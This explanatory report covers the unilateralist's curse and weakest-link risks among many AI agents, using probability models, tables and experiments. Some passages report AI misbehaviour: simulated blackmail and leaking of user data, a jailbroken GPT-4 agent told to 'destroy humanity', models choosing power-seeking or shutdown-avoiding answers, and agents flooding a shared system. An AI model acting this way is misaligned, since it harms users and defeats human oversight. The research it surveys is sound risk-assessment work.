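# The unilateralist's curse and weakest-link problems among many powerful AI agents

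## How one agent can decide the outcome for all

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of well-meaning agents to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone. The idea comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups form beliefs and act on them. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments are using many AI agents at once, and some of them can do things that nobody can reverse. In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, or a person, firm or state acting through such a system. In the older literature, agents are people and institutions.

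Suppose that fifty laboratories each run an AI agent that manages their research files, and that all fifty agents have access to the same trained model, one good enough at biology to help a stranger design a dangerous virus. Any of the agents can upload the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to a public server. An agent that does this cannot reverse it, since thousands of people may copy the file within an hour. Forty-nine agents decide against publication because they think it would do more harm than good. The fiftieth thinks vaccine makers would gain more than attackers and uploads the file, so the model becomes public despite the other forty-nine agents' decisions.

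The case is invented, but AI systems have tried to disclose information in tests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, describes simulations in which leading models, without being asked, sometimes attempted blackmail or tried to leak sensitive user information. The designers deliberately set up conflicts between the models' goals, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but give little idea of how common it is. The number of agents that could misbehave can also grow fast. Hammond, Chan and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that software is easy to duplicate and that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies.

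One claim about groups of powerful AI agents is that the most mistaken or most reckless member determines the outcome for everyone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a strong version of this claim about AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. The paper conjectures that if even one of several AGIs has no reason to avoid seizing power, every equilibrium involves some conflict, and that peace probably requires all of them to have such a reason. Its formal results cover a single AGI facing a single human authority, so the extension to many agents is a guess.

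The opposing claim is that fragmentation, the division of power and resources among many agents instead of one or a few, limits what the worst agent can do. The strength of this claim depends on each agent's reach, the most harm it can do by itself before others stop it. Reach depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it. Fragmentation does not help in the case of the fifty laboratories, because the upload takes almost no resources and is over before anyone can respond. If the fiftieth agent had instead tried to take over the other laboratories' computers by force, its small share of the total resources would have limited it a great deal.

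### Origin of the curse

The argument was circulating by 2012, when Armstrong wrote an addendum to it, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set out the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the final version, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

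In a unilateralist situation, each of several agents can undertake (or block) something that affects all of them, whatever the others want. In the model, all the agents want the common good, and the value of the act does not depend on who performs it. The agents differ only in their estimates of that value, and every estimate contains some error. A harmful act goes ahead if even one agent overrates it enough to think it good, and the chance of that rises with the number of agents. This is true even if the agents have no bias towards action and their errors are as often too low as too high, because an agent that underrates a harmful act does not act, just as it would not if it had judged the act correctly.

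In one of the paper's invented cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one believes that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. The same thing could happen without any misjudgement. If cooling is cheap, a nation that wants more of it than the rest sets the temperature for the world. Economists call an agent in this position a free driver. A reckless agent may estimate the harm to others accurately but act anyway because it gives that harm little weight. Better information could therefore stop the mistaken nation but would do little to stop a reckless one.

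The best-known historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a small number sent from England, reportedly remarking that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". They became the country's most hated pest. Bostrom and colleagues describe Australia as having virtually no wild rabbits until one man, out of the many who could have, introduced them.

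Genetic work has since confirmed part of this story and contradicted the rest. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared gene sequences from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread over thousands of kilometres, which the paper traced to the 24 animals that landed in Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. One man did decide the outcome for a continent, but he was far from the first to bring rabbits there. Five domestic rabbits came with the first British settlers in 1788, and at least 90 more importations followed over the next 70 years, as KVIA, a Texas broadcaster, reported. Those rabbits died out or stayed local. Austin's had wild ancestry, which Alves and colleagues think made them better suited to the bush.

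So the others had released rabbits many times rather than holding back, and had been lucky. Anyone in 1859 who knew that rabbits had been mostly harmless for seventy years had some reason to agree with Austin, which makes his error more forgivable and errors like it harder to catch. His motives also fit the model only loosely. He wanted game to shoot on his own estate, and may not have been weighing the common good at all.

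The motives were less mixed in the case of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s only a handful of governments knew how the weapon worked (Bostrom and colleagues count four; a judge at the time said five countries had it), and none of them had chosen to reveal it. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, prepared to print an explanation by the writer Howard Morland. Its editor was convinced that open debate would serve the country better than secrecy. The secretaries of state and defense told the court that the article would help spread the bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred publication because a later court could correct a wrong done to the magazine, but nobody could correct a nuclear war. After reading the experts on both sides, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically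 opposite opinions", which is the kind of disagreement the model assumes.

The order kept the secret for about six months. A computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby had worked out a design from public sources. A Wisconsin newspaper printed his letter in September, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The court had stopped only one of several agents who could reveal the secret. It is less clear how much harm followed. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes heavy industry and many skilled scientists. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing was a mistake.

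The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent or help, because a single agent can block it. This is called spoiling, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council does it by vetoing a resolution. The agent with the lowest estimate of the plan's value then decides the outcome, so good plans fail too often. For both versions, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which gives each agent a duty to be less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the curse.

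### The winner's curse

The argument has an older relative in auction theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains it with oil leases. Several companies bid for the right to drill in an unexplored area. The oil is worth the same to whichever company gets it, but nobody knows how much there is, so each runs its own geological tests. Write $\beta$ for the true value and $\varepsilon_b$ for the error in company $b$'s test, an error that is zero on average. The company's estimate is then $\theta_b = \beta + \varepsilon_b$. Whoever has the highest estimate bids the most and wins, so winning carries news: everyone else's tests looked worse. With two bidders, the value that company 1 should expect once it has won is

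$$E[\beta \mid \theta_1,\ \theta_2 < \theta_1] < \theta_1,$$

which is less than its own test suggested. Suppose four companies estimate a lease at 80, 95, 105 and 120 million dollars, and its true value is 100 million. Their average is exactly right, and the winner has still overrated the lease by a fifth. Robert Wilson gave the first rigorous analysis of this winner's curse in 1969, and evidence from offshore drilling leases followed in 1971.

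The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, with a drastic act in place of the lease and a decision to go ahead in place of the winning bid. But an oil company that overpays hurts itself, while an agent that releases a dangerous file hurts everybody. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the winner's curse is common in laboratory auctions, at least among inexperienced bidders. People who bid repeatedly can learn from their losses, but an agent deciding on an irreversible act may not get another chance.

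### Sums, minimums and maximums

"The worst agent decides" runs together two problems that the economics of public goods keeps apart. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules by which individual contributions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ produce the shared amount $X$:

- **Sum:** $X = x_1 + \dots + x_n$. Every contribution adds to the total.
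- **Weakest link:** $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The lowest contribution, such as the least care taken, sets the result for everyone.
- **Best shot:** $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The highest contribution, or a single act, sets the result for everyone.

Contributions of 2, 5 and 9 yield 16 if they are summed, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-link rule, a low island called Anarchia where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. The best-shot rule fits a search for a vaccine, where one laboratory's success is enough.

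The highest individual choice determines the outcome of a drastic act. If each laboratory's agent scores 1 for releasing the file and 0 for not releasing it, the highest score applies to everyone, so one release is enough. Hirshleifer studied this best-shot rule for public goods and found that it worsens their usual undersupply. When an act is harmful but an agent mistakes it for beneficial, the same rule produces too much of it.

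When agents share responsibility for preventing harm, the outcome often depends on the least careful one instead. If fifty agents work on one network and an intruder who breaks into any of them can reach the rest, the whole network is only as secure as the least secure agent. That agent may not be the one most likely to release the file, since a laboratory with excellent security may also be the most convinced that the release would be good for the world. Preventing the release therefore means restraining the agent most willing to act, while protecting the network means bringing the most careless agent up to standard. No single agent decides the outcome when harms merely add up, as when many agents each send slightly too much traffic over a network.

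The minimum rule also applies less widely than its examples suggest. Brooks objects that nothing stops a resident of Anarchia from building a dyke around a whole plot, including its inland border. If two owners divide a square island equally, each would need a dyke as long as three sides of the island instead of two. This costs more, but it protects the owner even if the neighbour is negligent. Agents on a network can often isolate themselves in the same way, but they then lose some of what makes the network useful.

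### Sorting an action

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether one agent can act alone, whether the act affects everyone, whether anybody can undo it, and whether the agent is mistaken or reckless. An act that needs partners gives each partner a chance to refuse, and one with purely local effects is a matter for the people nearby. Reversible acts can still cause problems. Bostrom and colleagues mention wasted effort and a possible tug-of-war between agents who do the thing and agents who undo it. Whether the agent is mistaken or reckless matters for the remedy, and this distinction resembles the one Hammond and colleagues draw between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where their goals differ.

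Releasing a dangerous model's weights is the closest case to the pure unilateralist's curse. Any agent that has the weights can release them, and no one can recall the copies. The agent most likely to do so is one that sincerely believes in openness and has misjudged the danger, though a reckless seller could cause the same harm. Whether everyone suffers depends on what else a user of the model would need. As with the bomb article, instructions do less harm where materials and skill are scarce.

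Attacking a rival's systems is harder to classify. One agent can launch the attack, but its success also depends on the rival's defences, so reach and the offence-defence balance matter more here than they do for an upload. The damage falls on the rival first and reaches others through shared infrastructure or retaliation. Backups may restore the data, but they will not end a war. Fear can drive an attack as well as recklessness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to build AGI and finds that when a player trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's, greater fear of catastrophe makes it more willing to pre-empt the rival. The paper presents this as the unilateralist's curse, which stretches the term, because the value of the act in the original model does not depend on who performs it, while the frightened player cares mainly about who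 does.

One agent can weaken security on a shared network by neglecting its own. Every agent that has not isolated itself is only as secure as the least secure agent on the network. Hammond and colleagues list cascading security failures among the risks of multi-agent systems. The negligent agent may have underestimated the threat, or it may be saving money at its neighbours' expense, and outsiders can hardly tell which. It can fix the vulnerability at any time before an intruder finds it, but once files are stolen, the theft cannot be undone. If the files include the weights of a dangerous model, the intruder becomes another agent able to release it.

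## Estimating the chance that at least one agent acts

The danger added by one more agent, such as an intruder with stolen weights, depends on how many agents could already take the same step and how likely each is to act. A simple model in the 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse uses these two numbers to calculate the probability that at least one agent acts. The model assumes that every agent is equally likely to err and that agents err independently, but both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

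### The 2016 model

Bostrom and colleagues consider $N$ agents, each able to carry out an act whose true value to everyone is $V^*$. If $V^*$ is negative, the act does more harm than good. No agent knows $V^*$. Agent $i$ has only an estimate,

$$\hat{V}_i = V^* + d_i,$$

where the error $d_i$ is random and independent of everyone else's. The agent acts if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful act, this happens only when the error is larger than $-V^*$. Write $F(x)$ for the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. The chance that one particular agent acts is then

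$$p = 1 - F(-V^*).$$

Each agent holds back with probability $1-p$. Because the errors are independent, all $N$ agents hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that at least one acts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

In the paper's main example, the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $V^* = -1$. An error exceeds 1 with probability 15.9%, so a single agent judges the act correctly 84.1% of the time. Four agents all judge it correctly 50.1% of the time, so $P$ is 49.9%. The paper rounds this up and describes four agents as passing 50%. $P$ is 57.8% for five agents and 96.8% for twenty.

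This can happen without selfishness or bias, because one agent's decision to go ahead is enough. That rule is almost harmless when the act is good. If $V^* = +1$, five agents miss the opportunity only if all five underrate it enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast the unilateralist's curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Under the theorem, when people judge independently and are each right more often than not, the group's average judgement improves as the group grows. But the highest individual judgement gets worse. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the largest error averages 1.2 in a group of five, 2.5 in a group of a hundred and 3.2 in a group of a thousand. A large population of agents may therefore judge very well collectively and still be dangerous if any member can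 act alone.

Bias changes the probability that at least one agent acts but doesn't remove the effect. If every agent overrates the act by an extra half unit, the five-agent figure rises from 58% to 84%. If every agent underrates it by a full unit, the figure falls to 11%, but with 31 agents it is back above 50%. The 2013 version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues includes a short proof that $P$ rises towards 1 as $N$ grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the act is worse than that limit. In that case no agent ever makes a big enough mistake, and $P$ stays at zero however many agents there are.

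### Worse acts need more agents

The harm from an act with a value of −1 is only as large as a typical error. Many of the acts people worry about are much worse, so an agent would have to make a far larger error to mistake one for a good act. The table applies the formula to worse acts, again with standard normal errors.

| Value of the act | One agent | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Agents needed for $P$ above 50% |
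|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 96.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 36.9% | 90.0% | over 99.9% | 31 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 2.7% | 12.6% | 74.1% | 514 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 3.1% | about 22,000 |

Among a hundred agents, at least one is almost certain to carry out the mildly harmful act, but it is fairly unlikely that any will carry out the one at −3. With a thousand agents, the act at −3 becomes likely too. The model is reassuring in that each further step down the table takes many more agents than the last before the act becomes likely.

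The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Under that assumption, it takes about 2.4 million agents for $P$ to pass 50% for an act at −5. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, about 1,600 agents are enough. The two distributions might be hard to tell apart from everyday misjudgements alone, because they differ most in the errors that almost never turn up in a test.

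### Reckless agents

The model leaves out reckless agents. We can add them by giving agent $i$ a private gain $g_i$ from the act and letting it act whenever $\hat{V}_i + g_i > 0$. It then acts with probability $1 - F(-V^* - g_i)$. If the act's true value is −3, an agent with a private gain of 2 acts with probability 15.9%, over a hundred times the probability for an agent with no private gain. As the errors shrink to zero, the probability that a well-meaning agent acts also falls to zero, while an agent with a private gain of 4 becomes certain to act.

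Once agents differ, the formula needs a separate probability for each:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i).$$

If 999 of 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year and the other has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one acts is about 1.1% a year. The single reckless agent accounts for about 91% of that risk. Removing it would cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, while removing 500 of the others would leave the risk at about 1.05%. An inspector with limited time would therefore do best to spend nearly all of it looking for the reckless agent. Random sampling is a poor way to find it, because a sample of 50 agents would miss it 95% of the time.

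The advice changes when there are enough careful agents. Ten thousand of them carry as much risk as the one reckless agent, and among a million there would be a 63% chance that at least one acts. In a population that large, lowering each careful agent's chance of acting reduces the risk more than catching one reckless agent, unless the number of reckless agents grows with the population.

A small share of people commit most violent crime. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) traced the convictions of nearly 2.4 million people in Sweden and found the concentration given in its title. Each person in that 1% had at least three convictions for violence, so the courts had a record to go by. An AI agent that does something irreversible may have no earlier record.

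An AI agent's recklessness can also come from whoever instructs it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts how, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, which was told to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. Thousands of other users had access to the same model and gave it ordinary work. Someone who tested the model under ordinary instructions would have learned little about ChaosGPT, whose chance of attempting something drastic was close to 1 because somebody had asked for it.

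When agents differ because of ordinary variation in their instructions, researchers can estimate the worst case without testing every agent. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that fit a model to a particular job. They then gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model chose that answer. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small sample, fitted a line to how fast the extremes grew with sample size, and extended the line to populations of up to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average.

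That is a good result, but the test is weak because choosing an answer is very different from taking a drastic step. The method also assumes that the agents in use resemble those in the sample, which would not include an instruction like ChaosGPT's.

### Independent and identical errors

Independence is the other doubtful assumption. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues use the story as an example of unilateral action, but it also shows how people can come to share an error. Rotblat had correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments.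 They were reading the same war news, so any of them could have overestimated the threat at the same time.

AI agents may share far more than news, since many are copies of one model. If their errors were identical, every copy would reach the same estimate, so the chance that at least one acts would stay at $p$ (15.9% in the main example) however many copies there were. But whenever one copy acted, they all would. The average number of agents that act is $Np$, or 3.2 out of twenty, whether their errors are independent or identical. With independent errors, a few agents nearly always act, whereas with identical errors, none act 84% of the time and all twenty act the rest of the time.

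Whether identical errors are worse than independent ones depends on the act. A second upload of the same dangerous file adds almost no harm to the first, so identical errors make that disaster less likely without making it much worse. Identical errors are worse when each additional agent that acts adds to the damage.

Experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that copies of the same model behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls its agents "low variance". In one trial, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Agents that were free to write a story about anything repeatedly called it "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the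 agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. When agents had to share a system for running jobs, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

The agreement on branch names is striking because an agent could have picked almost anything. But 12 of the 30 agents picked a different name, and when an act needs only one agent, a single unusual choice can be enough to bring it about. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

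Copies of a model with the same instructions don't all make the same errors, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Copies of one model therefore share a tendency to act, but which copy acts is random. When the act is rare and the tendency is known, the copies are much closer to the independent case than the branch names suggest.

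An assessor seldom knows how likely each copy is to act, and this uncertainty is shared across all the copies. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that each copy's yearly chance of acting is one in a million, but allows a 10% chance that a hidden flaw in all of them makes it one in a thousand. With 10,000 copies, putting the average probability into the formula gives $P$ = 64%, but the right answer is about 11%. If the flaw exists, about ten copies will act in the year on average, so at least one almost certainly will. If it doesn't, probably none will.

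Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Errors coincided more among more accurate models. Forecasts are closer to the estimates in the 2016 model, since both put a number on something unknown. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

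Correlation at that level lowers $P$ a good deal without capping it at $p$. Here is the main example again, with $V^* = -1$ and normal errors that are equally correlated between every pair of agents:

| Correlation between errors | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.77 | 45% | 73% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

It is tempting to take a shortcut here and replace $N$ with a smaller "effective" number of agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for panels of models that vote on a question. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth

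$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families came out at between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three sets of language questions, while the human figures were between 4 and 5.8. The formula is right for averages, which is what a vote depends on, but it fails for the highest estimate. Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones when averaged. Putting 1.9 into the 2016 formula gives a 28% chance that someone acts, and the true figure is about 65%.

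Correlations between pairs of agents do not determine the chance that at least one acts, either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, these correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. The same is true of the chance that at least one fails. Suppose three agents each err half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, at least one agent errs 87.5% of the time. But the same error rates and pairwise correlations are also possible if either no agents or exactly two err each time, which makes the chance 75%, or if either one or all three err, which makes it 100%. When Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. That ratio is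 uncertain because it rests on 17 problems.

These results also complicate the usual advice to mix models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activations of 15 models. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. Lower correlation helps when the second model checks the first, but it slightly raises the chance of a harmful action when either can act alone. For two agents that each err 15.9% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the chance that at least one errs from 24.4% to 25.7%.

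### What an assessor has to estimate

For AI agents, even $N$ is hard to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and that Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of a customer's requests come from the same agent. The relevant $N$ is also much smaller than the number of agents in use, because it includes only those able to carry out the act in question. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Very few of these can have affected everyone.

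The chance that at least one agent acts will change over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing capacity available for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of agents able to take some drastic step grew as fast and each remained as likely to act, a 1% yearly risk would become 4.5%.

The chance that a single agent acts is even harder to estimate, because the values that matter are too small to observe directly. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent acts less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials in which it never acts. Forecasting from smaller samples helps. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse across 90,000, and their predictions were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability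 of a harmful answer by several factors of ten, so a figure measured in one setting may not apply in another. A tenfold error can change the conclusion. For a million independent agents with a one-in-a-million chance each, $P$ is 63%. If the true chance is ten times lower, $P$ is below 10%, and if it is ten times higher, an act is practically certain. All of this assumes that agents act whenever their estimate of the action's value is positive, but agents that know about the curse can require a higher estimate before acting.

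Correlation is probably the least known input. The studies above measured it on quiz questions, forecasts and true-or-false claims, and applying their results to decisions about drastic acts is a guess. Even without knowing the correlation, an assessor can put limits on $P$. It is at least as large as the highest individual chance and no larger than the sum of all the individual chances, however the agents' errors are related. For the population with one reckless agent, those limits are 1% and 1.1%, so correlation hardly matters. For a million equally careful agents, they are one in a million and 100%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how correlated the agents' errors are.

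## Estimating how far the least careful agent sets everyone's safety

The safety of a shared network can depend on the agent that takes the least care, whereas a drastic act needs only the agent that judges it most favourably. Suppose that three developers run agents on one network and that their care against intruders scores 2, 5 and 9. An intruder who gets past the first developer can reach the other two, so all three have a protection of 2, and the extra care taken by the second and third adds nothing. If the third developer can add 3 more units of care, using them on its own systems leaves everyone at 2, while using them to help the first developer raises everyone to 5. After that, each further unit of protection takes two units of care, because the first and second developers must both improve.

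### Who sets the level

The third developer could also cut its own care from 9 to 2 and be no less safe. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out what agents choose when they face incentives like this. Agent $i$ gains $v_i$ if the shared system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort $x_i$, so it expects

$$P(F(x_1, \dots, x_n))\,v_i - c_i x_i.$$

Here $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, and $P$ converts the result into the probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort increases $P$ by less than the one before. An agent protecting the system alone would add effort until the cost of one more unit equaled its benefit, at $P'(x) = c_i/v_i$. Agents with a high benefit relative to their cost therefore want more protection than others.

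Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety, because nobody gains by making more effort than that agent. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the agent with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the rest free ride.

Suppose $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$ and three agents each gain 1 if the system works but lose 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively, per unit of effort. On their own, they would accept failure rates of 20%, 10% and 1%. Under the weakest-link rule, all three get 20%, while under either of the other rules they get 1%. The first agent can hold everyone at 20% without being foolish or malicious, because it loses more per unit of effort than the others do.

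The three could do better, since their total gain is largest when the failure rate equals their average cost, about 10.3%. The first agent would lose by taking that much care, but the other two would gain more than three times what it loses, so they could pay it to do so and still gain. This is the economic argument for helping developers that lag behind.

Varian also finds that when agents' costs differ, adding agents makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If costs in the example are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2, a system with one agent fails 10% of the time on average. With four agents, the failure rate is 4% under the sum rule and 16% under the weakest-link rule. With nineteen, the rates are 1% and 19%. Most of the increase under the weakest-link rule comes from the first few added agents, and the rate cannot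 exceed 20% because no agent in the example has a cost above 0.2. In a real network, the limit would depend on how careless the worst agent that could join would be.

### Free riding

Hirshleifer was more hopeful about the same rule. Agents usually supply too little of a public good because they rely on each other's efforts, but he found this problem much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. An agent that takes less care than everyone else lowers its own protection too, so it cannot rely on the others to make up for it. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

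In Varian's model, if all the agents have the same costs and benefits, the level of security they choose under the weakest-link rule is also the best one for the group, however many of them there are. Hirshleifer's optimism therefore applies to a network of similar companies with similar amounts to lose, while Varian's warning applies to a network that connects a bank to a hobbyist, who has little to lose from a break-in and finds security expensive.

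Both results assume that the agents settle on the highest level of care they would all accept, but they might not. If everyone else's care is at 1, an agent does best by choosing 1 too. Any common level from zero up to the one the least motivated agent wants is therefore stable. Varian shows that this problem disappears if the agents choose in turn and can see earlier choices, because the first to choose knows that the next will match it. But agents on a network rarely see how careful their neighbours are.

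### Experiments with people

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play under all three rules. The theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players chose in turn, but only partly reached the prediction when players chose simultaneously, by sealed bid.

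The best-known test of simultaneous choice is Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. A player earned 20 cents more for each step up in the group's lowest choice and 10 cents less for each step up in their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. In all seven groups, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When the same two people played repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

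These players all had the same costs and benefits, the case where Varian's model predicts no problem. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others would do. The payoffs show why group size matters so much. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be just over 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 others choosing independently each have to be about 95% likely to do so. Di Girolamo (2015) found an effect of size in much smaller groups too, with groups of three coordinating more easily than groups of six.

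Players in that game at least knew what each level of effort would earn, but people who protect a network seldom know how much care is enough to keep an intruder out. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 580 students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens, and every member of a group lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to give enough tokens, and under the sum rule, the group's total had to be high enough. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens a person, while others knew only its possible range. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

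| Threshold per person | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

Average contributions under the weakest-link rule hardly changed between these versions. The collapse in success came largely from a few people. When students knew the threshold, 99% of them gave at least 15 tokens. With the widest range, 5% gave nothing, and at that rate about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one person who gives nothing. An assessor who looked only at average care would have missed that groups went from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

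The contrast with the sum rule is less certain. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, doubt about the threshold also ruined cooperation under the sum rule, and Carlsson and colleagues cannot fully explain why their students did better.

The figures in the table come from a round in which students first made non-binding pledges to their group about how much they would give. These pledges raised the share of weakest-link groups that reached the known threshold to 90%, from 30% in an earlier round without pledges. They helped much less when the threshold could lie anywhere from 10 to 20, raising the success rate from 2% to 15%.

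### Teams of AI agents

Language models do well in laboratory weakest-link games. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in minimum-effort games consistently chose efficient levels and scored far above people. This suggests that copies of a model may avoid falling into low effort as Van Huyck's groups did, since a model that always chooses high effort can count on its copies to do the same. But the game is famous, so the models may have learned the right answer from descriptions of it. Models did worse in a game where groups had to reach a target with feedback only on the group as a whole. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that larger groups did worse in this game, and that the decline was often steeper for models than for people. Some people made the task easier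 by keeping the same guess throughout a game, but no model did. This game tests coordination in general, since no single lowest choice sets the result.

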